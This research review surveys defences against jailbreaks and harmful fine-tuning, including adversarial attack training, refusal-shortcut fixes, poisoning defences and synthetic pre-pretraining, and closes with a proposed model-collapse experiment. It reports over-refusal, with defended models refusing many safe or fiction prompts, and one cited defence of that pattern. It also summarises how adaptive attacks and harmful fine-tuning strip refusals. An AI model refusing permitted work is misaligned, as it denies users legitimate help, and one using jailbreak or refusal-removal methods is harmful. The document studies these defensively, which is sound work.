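In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested variety more directly. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning without showing it any known jailbreak, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the attacks it found. On five attack families the defender had never seen, the average harm score, which also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, fell by 43.2%. As a control, they repeated the training with stored attacks from one of the five families. The score then fell by only 28.6%, although the control had already seen attacks from that family.

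That is good evidence that training on varied attacks protects more widely than training on a single known kind, but the protection was uneven. The harm score fell by half to three-quarters for one family of attacks and by only 20–28% for an attack that adapts to the model's refusals. It rose for translated requests on one of the two test sets, from 0.040 to 0.115.

### The price in refused requests

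Llama-3-8B answered 165 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts before DAT and 116 afterwards. It also answered 116 after training on embedding attacks alone, so the generated prompts do not seem to have reduced the number further. They may have done so for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 74.8% of the safe prompts originally, 54.4% after training on embedding attacks and 46.4% after DAT.

An attack success rate means little without the share of safe prompts the model answers, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals for three rounds. Afterwards, no attack worked on the training behaviours, but the model answered only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. In another of the paper's experiments, one round of training produced a model that answered 75.6% of the safe prompts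 when the training data included ordinary conversations, and none when it did not.

Tests of general ability don't reveal this kind of damage. Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on MMLU before DAT and 63.9% after it. Few MMLU questions resemble requests that a model should refuse.

Two defences can be compared fairly only at the same level of over-refusal. Hu and colleagues made this comparison by varying the weight of the ordinary conversations and the number of attack steps. At each level of compliance with safe prompts, DAT resisted more of the diffusion-written attacks than the other defences did. Even with compliance close to the original model's, it was about as robust as earlier methods. So, at least for that attack, a developer can choose how much usefulness to give up for robustness.

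Some researchers report robustness at no such cost. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, reports that training an attacker and a defender together improved safety without "excessive refusals". Whether such a claim holds depends a good deal on which harmless prompts the researchers use. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that their model refused none of 100 everyday instructions. The same model answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and only 8% of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

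The two refusal figures are compatible because everyday instructions rarely look like attacks, so a model can refuse everything that does and still rarely refuse everyday instructions. Zero refusals out of 100 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern, arguing that many real jailbreaks use fiction and role play, so the protection comes from refusing these requests. That may be acceptable for a bank's chatbot, but it would make the model nearly unusable for a novelist.

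### Attack forms on harmless requests

If attacks in the training data always come with refusals, the model can learn to refuse based on an attack's form. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls such forms "refusal shortcuts". Jia and Liang had found essentially the same problem, where a model could identify the attack by the position of a sentence. A model that relies on these shortcuts misses harmful requests in new forms and refuses harmless requests in familiar ones.

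The remedy is to use the same forms for harmful and harmless requests. Wu and colleagues took 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests and rewrote each in the same seven ways, including as role play. Each target answer first restates the plain request, then responds to it. Kanaan and colleagues' mix of false and genuine notices follows similar logic.

One version of the training, A-GCRT, also penalises inconsistency. It takes three rewritten forms of the same request and computes a refusal score s for each, which is the score of the likeliest refusing token minus that of the likeliest answering token. The penalty is

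variance of s across the three forms + γ × shortfall from a set margin

where γ is a weight. The first term pushes the model to make the same decision whatever the form. The second pushes the average score up for harmful requests and down for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would also be consistent.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the choice of training matters. SORRY-Bench supplied the harmful requests, in five altered forms, and OR-Bench supplied harmless requests that look suspicious. WIFA-Boost is a second version that prioritizes safety.

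| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Altered harmful requests refused (%) | Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.0 | 78.9 |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| A-GCRT | 46.7 | 17.4 |

A-GCRT is the only method here that made the model both safer and less likely to refuse these harmless requests. It also reduced the success rate of 15 attack families that were absent from training. Averaged over three models, that rate fell from 47.2% to 12.4%, and to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost.

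The improvement in over-refusal is less general than it appears in the table. Wu and colleagues tested three models with two sources of harmful requests each, and A-GCRT reduced refusals on OR-Bench only for Qwen. In the four tests with the other two models, refusals rose by 8 to 13 percentage points. Even for Qwen, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. Still, A-GCRT raised over-refusal much less than most other defences did, so over-refusal seems to depend partly on what the harmless training examples look like.

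### The precedent from image recognition

Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated data improved adversarial training for images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers on attacked versions of images from a diffusion model, using no outside photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best model correctly classified 70.69% of attacked images, 4.58 percentage points above the previous record.

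The generated images help reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to drop during adversarial training even though the loss on the training images keeps falling. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. They improved results a little more by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image.

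Progress has since required much more compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable guarantees, reports a record of 74% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) set that record with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ training operations. Its scaling laws predict a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many. The paper describes the compute needed to match human performance as impractically high.

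These image-classifier experiments support generating more training examples, though with steeply diminishing returns. They provide little evidence about new kinds of attack, because the attacker could change each pixel only up to the same small limit in training and testing. The classifier was tested on new images but never on a new set of permitted changes. Nobody has written down such a set for language, where an attacker can reword, translate or invent a story.

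### When someone else runs the attacks

Robustness figures also depend on who does the testing. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models, at least one attack succeeded on 47% of behaviours for Llama and 44% for Qwen, compared with 36% and 18% in the DAT paper. Most of the difference comes from one automated attack, whose success rate against Qwen rose from 0% to 35%, so the results depend heavily on that attack's settings and budget.

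They also found that DAT had taught Qwen a very narrow way of refusing. Of 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. When the researchers forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused outright. It mostly produced broken text and occasionally complied.

Their own method, adversarial self-distillation, trains the model to stop complying partway through an answer. The model answers a request modified by an attack, while a frozen copy sees the original request, which it would normally refuse. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. This corrects the model where its own answer goes wrong, instead of only training it on a refusal written in advance.

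| Model | At least one attack succeeds (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14 | 31.2 |

For Llama this is a clear improvement on DAT, with far fewer successful attacks and slightly less over-refusal. Qwen also became more robust, but it refused 68% of safe prompts that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, up from 8%. In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. The training attacks were of the same kinds as the test attacks, though for different harmful behaviours, so the low success rates are not evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

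*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint evaluation by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one and had plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against the three defences that trained models on attacks, they succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Human red-teamers, as a group, succeeded in every scenario they tried.

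Nasr and colleagues say that training on fixed collections of attacks is to blame. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. DAT, self-distillation and GPT-Red's self-play all include such a search, so they may hold up better, but none of them was among the 12 defences tested. Until they face attackers like those Nasr and colleagues used, their published attack success rates are best read as lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

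## Does early exposure protect a model from bad training data later?

Early exposure can protect a model from bad training data later only if the protection lasts through further training, which changes the same parameters that hold it. Researchers can test this directly by training an exposed model and an unexposed one on the same bad data and comparing the damage.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, come closest to running this test on language models. They found that training briefly on synthetic data first helps a model cope with random noise in later training data. But the synthetic data that helped most was quite unlike the noise.

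### A first stage of structured gibberish

The added stage comes before pretraining, and the model spends it learning to predict sequences from 1,000 recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running internal state. The researchers set the networks' parameters at random and never trained them. At each step, a network computes

hₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + W hₜ₋₁

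next-token probabilities = softmax(C hₜ)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the previous token, h is the internal state (a list of 64 numbers), and A, W and C are random matrices. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and continues for 2,048 tokens. The output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones through h, so a model has something to learn.

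Guo and colleagues then pretrained the model on web text with some sequences replaced by random tokens from the vocabulary. Afterwards they measured its loss on clean text.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model first on 65 million synthetic tokens lowered its final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 at noise levels of up to 15%. At 15% noise, the model needed 49% fewer pretraining tokens to match the final loss of a model without this first stage. Counting the synthetic tokens, which amount to 4% of the pretraining budget, the total saving is about 45%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the first stage lowered perplexity at 15% noise from 160 to 94, compared with 114 for an ordinary model trained without noise.

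The researchers compared several kinds of first stage on a smaller, 160-million-parameter model. The table shows each one's reduction in final loss compared with no first stage.

| Data in the first stage | No noise later | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Interleaved pairs of brackets | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Extra web text | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
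| Random recurrent networks | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

The top row is the key control because random tokens are the same kind of noise that was in the later training data. If early exposure to this noise protected the model, this first stage should have worked best. At noise levels of up to 30%, its gain was at most a quarter of the gain from the recurrent networks. It did better at 50% noise, but the loss of the untreated models varied so much between runs at that level that some of the gain could be due to chance.

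To find out what kind of structure mattered, Guo and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to the recurrent networks' output. These models reproduced how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred, but not the longer-range dependencies. Training first on the simple models' output lowered the loss by at most 0.014, compared with 0.026 to 0.052 for the original sequences.

The benefit is fairly sensitive to how the sequences are generated and how long the first stage lasts. Sequences from only one or ten recurrent networks helped little, and about 1,000 networks worked best. Using fewer distinct tokens also weakened the effect. Most of the benefit disappeared when the networks had an internal state of 512 numbers or more, presumably because their output was too hard to learn. At 30% noise, a first stage of 100 training steps did slight harm, 500 steps gave about the greatest benefit,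 and longer stages added nothing.

### Protection or a head start?

The first stage also helped when the later text contained no added noise. For the larger model, this gain accounts for at least two-thirds of the benefit at every noise level. Much of the effect is therefore a head start in learning from text.

In this experiment, noise harms the model by giving it useless training examples and by taking the place of real text, so a model trained with 50% noise reads only half as much real text. Guo and colleagues also trained the small models for twice as long, which makes it possible to separate the two effects, because 20,000 steps with 50% noise contain as much real text as 10,000 clean steps.

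| First stage | Final loss, 10,000 clean steps | Final loss, 20,000 steps with 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.656 |
| Random recurrent networks | 3.603 | 3.625 |

With the amount of real text held equal, the noise raised the loss by 0.029 in untreated models and by 0.022 in treated ones. The comparison is rough, because the learning rate falls more slowly in a longer run. But it suggests that resistance to the noise itself accounts for very little of the benefit, perhaps 0.007. The rest comes from the treated models learning more efficiently, which matters most when real text is scarce.

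Longer training also shrank the advantage. At 50% noise, it fell from 0.057 after 10,000 steps to 0.031 after 20,000. One would expect this if the first stage speeds up learning without changing the predictions the model eventually reaches.

The researchers have separate evidence that the first stage changes how a model handles noise. They corrupted random tokens in clean text and measured how much the model, at those positions, attended to earlier corrupted tokens, which can't help it predict anything. Straight after the first stage, treated models attended to these tokens more than untrained models did. During noisy pretraining, attention to corrupted tokens rose in the untreated models, but in the treated models it fell below the untreated level within 2,000 steps and stayed there, mainly because of changes in the later layers. So the first stage made the models more likely to learn to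 ignore noise during noisy pretraining, but didn't teach them this by itself. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the change in attention causes the lower loss.

### Why the structure has to come first

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, gave larger models a first stage of training, mostly with bracket sequences and without adding noise. After 100 billion tokens of pretraining, 3-billion-parameter models still scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on average across ten benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. A first stage on ordinary text made little difference.

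The choice of synthetic task mattered far more than model size. One task, in which the model removes repeated tokens from a list, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The tasks that helped all require the model to find a specific earlier position in the sequence, such as the opening bracket that matches a closing one. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the first stage improves retrieval over long distances. This fits the finding that the recurrent networks' output stopped helping once it lost its longer-range dependencies.

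*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) varied when a model trained on synthetic data. The data simulates a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. Training a 135-million-parameter model on this data before any text raised its F1 score on questions that need several steps of reasoning by up to 3.9 points. The same training helped less partway through pretraining and did not help after it.

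The researchers also repeated the synthetic stage three times during pretraining. This raised scores on two sets of questions and lowered them on a third, compared with the initial stage alone. Synthetic data based on a queue, where the first item added is the first removed, left the model worse at such questions than no synthetic data.

In another experiment, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the parameters of a model trained on the stack data, which preserved their sizes but destroyed whatever the model had learned. The shuffled model still learned a new task somewhat faster than an untrained one. This may explain the small gain that Guo and colleagues saw from random tokens, since even a first stage of training with nothing to learn might bring the parameters to sizes that make later learning easier.

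If timing matters as much for noise as for reasoning, a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model has missed the chance to use this method.

### Random noise and model-written text

Random tokens contain no pattern, so a model can do no better than give every token the same probability. Model-written text contains many patterns, and a model that trains on it will learn them if the text isn't marked as synthetic. A first stage that makes a model learn from text more efficiently could also make it learn these patterns more efficiently.

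Guo and colleagues also tested noise that occurs naturally on the web, such as listings, advertisements and boilerplate, and the first stage helped more on this text than on cleaner text. But they classed documents as noisy if they had a high loss under another language model. Zhu and colleagues found that model-written text usually has a low loss, so most of it would probably have been classed as clean.

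These experiments show that early training can affect how a model responds to later data, which is a premise of the digital vaccine, but they don't show that exposure to synthetic text would protect a model from collapse.

### Training on simulated poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tried a closer analogue of vaccination by adapting adversarial training to protect image classifiers from data poisoning. An attacker can make the finished network misclassify a chosen image or respond to a trigger by slightly changing some training images. At each step, the method simulates a poisoning attack on part of the batch, aimed at other images in the same batch, and then trains the network on the whole batch with the correct labels.

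The experiments covered seven combinations of attack and training method, most of them tested 20 times. The attacks succeeded in 56–100% of trials on undefended networks and 0–25% on defended ones. In one comparison, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased training time from eight minutes to 40.

In most of these tests, the defence stayed on while the network trained on poisoned data. One test checked whether the protection lasted after the defence was turned off. The researchers trained a network with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without it. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an undefended network and 10% with the defence still on.

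Most of the protection therefore remained after the exposure ended. But the retraining changed only the last layer, so everything the other layers had learned stayed in place. Fine-tuning a language model usually affects every layer, even when it trains only small added matrices, so it would be a much harder test of the protection.

Familiarity with the attack helped in these experiments, unlike in Guo and colleagues' control. One reason may be that every simulated poison came with a correct label, whereas random tokens have no correct answer for the model to learn. But the protection could be narrow. Against backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, training with patches of random noise cut the success rate of a noise-like trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a logo-shaped trigger only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other images reduced both rates to about 26%.

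The approach hasn't become the standard defence for language models. Chen and colleagues, in a survey of data security covering work up to May 2026, name data cleaning as the main defence against poisoning and associate adversarial training with defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Rehearsing harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful questions and answers can cheaply remove its refusals, whether through a company's fine-tuning service or on a downloaded model. Developers have tried to make models resistant in advance to such training, and they often call this immunisation too.

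Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what such a defence should achieve:

- **Resistance:** harmful fine-tuning fails however long it runs (strong resistance), or takes more training steps than the attacker can afford (weak resistance).
- **Stability:** the model stays about as capable on harmless tasks as before.
- **Generalisation:** the defence works against harmful data that the developer did not have.
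- **Trainability:** other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional.

The best-known methods simulate the later damage during safety training. One called Vaccine disturbs the model's embeddings while it learns to refuse, so that its refusals should survive similar shifts later. Another, Booster, simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model if that step would have made harmful answers more probable. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, use a similar penalty. In its simplest form it is

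L(θ) − L(θ − ρ g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ ‖g‖

where L is the loss on harmful answers, g is its gradient and ρ is the size of the simulated step. Making the penalty small leaves the model on a plateau, where the first steps of harmful training change little. The structure is that of adversarial training, but the simulated attack changes the model's parameters instead of its input.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these methods on three models and three fine-tuning tasks, with harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data. Averaged over the nine combinations, the models gave harmful answers 32% of the time after ordinary safety training, 36% with Vaccine, 13% with Booster and 7% with the new method. Vaccine led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary safety training in only three of the nine combinations.

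The results are worse when an attacker has the model's weights and trains only on harmful data. With the new method, the share of harmful answers was 1% after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Two older defences had similar results after 100 passes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, which Rosati and colleagues call weak resistance.

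Tests before fine-tuning can't reveal differences in how well models keep refusing after training on bad data. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models trained with Vaccine or Booster refused every harmful prompt at first. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the refusal rate was 30% with Vaccine and 50% with Booster.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that both methods depend heavily on careful tuning, and that researchers have mostly tested them on harmful data similar to the data used in the defence. Simulating stronger attacks during training may help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a defence trained against larger simulated attacks had much lower attack success rates than Vaccine and Booster on all three of its benchmarks.

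Independent testing has found weaker protection. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, gave a simulated attacker 40 attempts to find good settings for each attack, and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. On two of the three models they defended with Booster, the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine, severely damaged the general ability of the Llama models, and their harmfulness still reached 0.70 or more.

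The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. When the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and to 0.41 on another. Rehearsal may therefore help a company whose fine-tuning service limits what customers can do. For a downloadable model, the evidence so far is that a determined attacker will overcome these defences.

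### The missing collapse experiment

A literature search found no study that injects synthetic data into a model's training and then runs several generations of recursive training, though one may exist. Myakala and colleagues list the main remedies for model collapse, such as accumulating real data, checking answers and correcting the output between generations. None of these remedies exposes a model to synthetic text in advance, and neither does ForTIFAI, a method by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues.

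Testing this would require a different design from most collapse studies. If each generation starts from fresh parameters, exposing the first model to synthetic data can affect later models only through the text that model writes. Every generation should therefore start from a copy of the same exposed model, then train on text from the previous generation. Early exposure couldn't restore facts missing from that text, but it might help the model retain what it had learned from real data.

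Four versions of the first model would be enough for a start. All would train on the same real text, with an additional 5% of tokens that differs between them:

| Version | Additional training |
|---|---|
| No injection | Some of the same real text again |
| Unlabelled injection | Model-written documents |
| Labelled injection | The same documents, each after a line stating that a model wrote it |
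| Structured control | Sequences from random recurrent networks |

Repeating real text lets the uninjected version train for just as long without new information. The structured control would show whether any benefit comes from exposure to model-written text or only from the head start that Guo and colleagues found.

In the later rounds, all synthetic text should be unmarked, as it usually is on the web. Each version should receive the same number of samples per round, because *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that sample size affects how fast models collapse. Each version should also receive the same share of new real text, perhaps none in one set of runs and half in another. Each round's data should replace the old data instead of adding to it, because replacement does more damage, which makes protection easier to detect. The models should sample each token from their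 learned probabilities, since more cautious settings would remove rare wording on their own.

Researchers would need to measure at least three things after every round. Loss on unseen human text shows the overall damage. To check whether the model retains rare patterns, they could plant 1,000 invented facts in the original real text at known low frequencies and count how many each generation of the model can still complete. They should also test accuracy on tasks, because Shinnick and colleagues saw reasoning improve while loss on text stayed about the same.

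The comparison should use each version's own starting point:

protection = rise in loss without injection − rise in loss with injection

Injecting unlabelled synthetic data will probably raise the model's loss on human text before the first round. The final loss alone would mix that initial harm with any later protection. Subtracting the loss measured before the first round from the final loss gives the change during the rounds. The same subtraction works for lost facts and lost accuracy.

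If the versions exposed to model-written text declined more slowly than both the uninjected version and the structured control, that would support the digital vaccine idea. If only the labelled version declined more slowly, that would support Raza and colleagues' insistence on labels, at least for this harm.

The experiment needs a modest amount of compute. Guo and colleagues' small models each took about an hour to pretrain on one GPU. Testing four versions with two shares of real text, over seven rounds and three repetitions, takes 168 training runs of that length, or about a week on one GPU, plus the time to generate the text.
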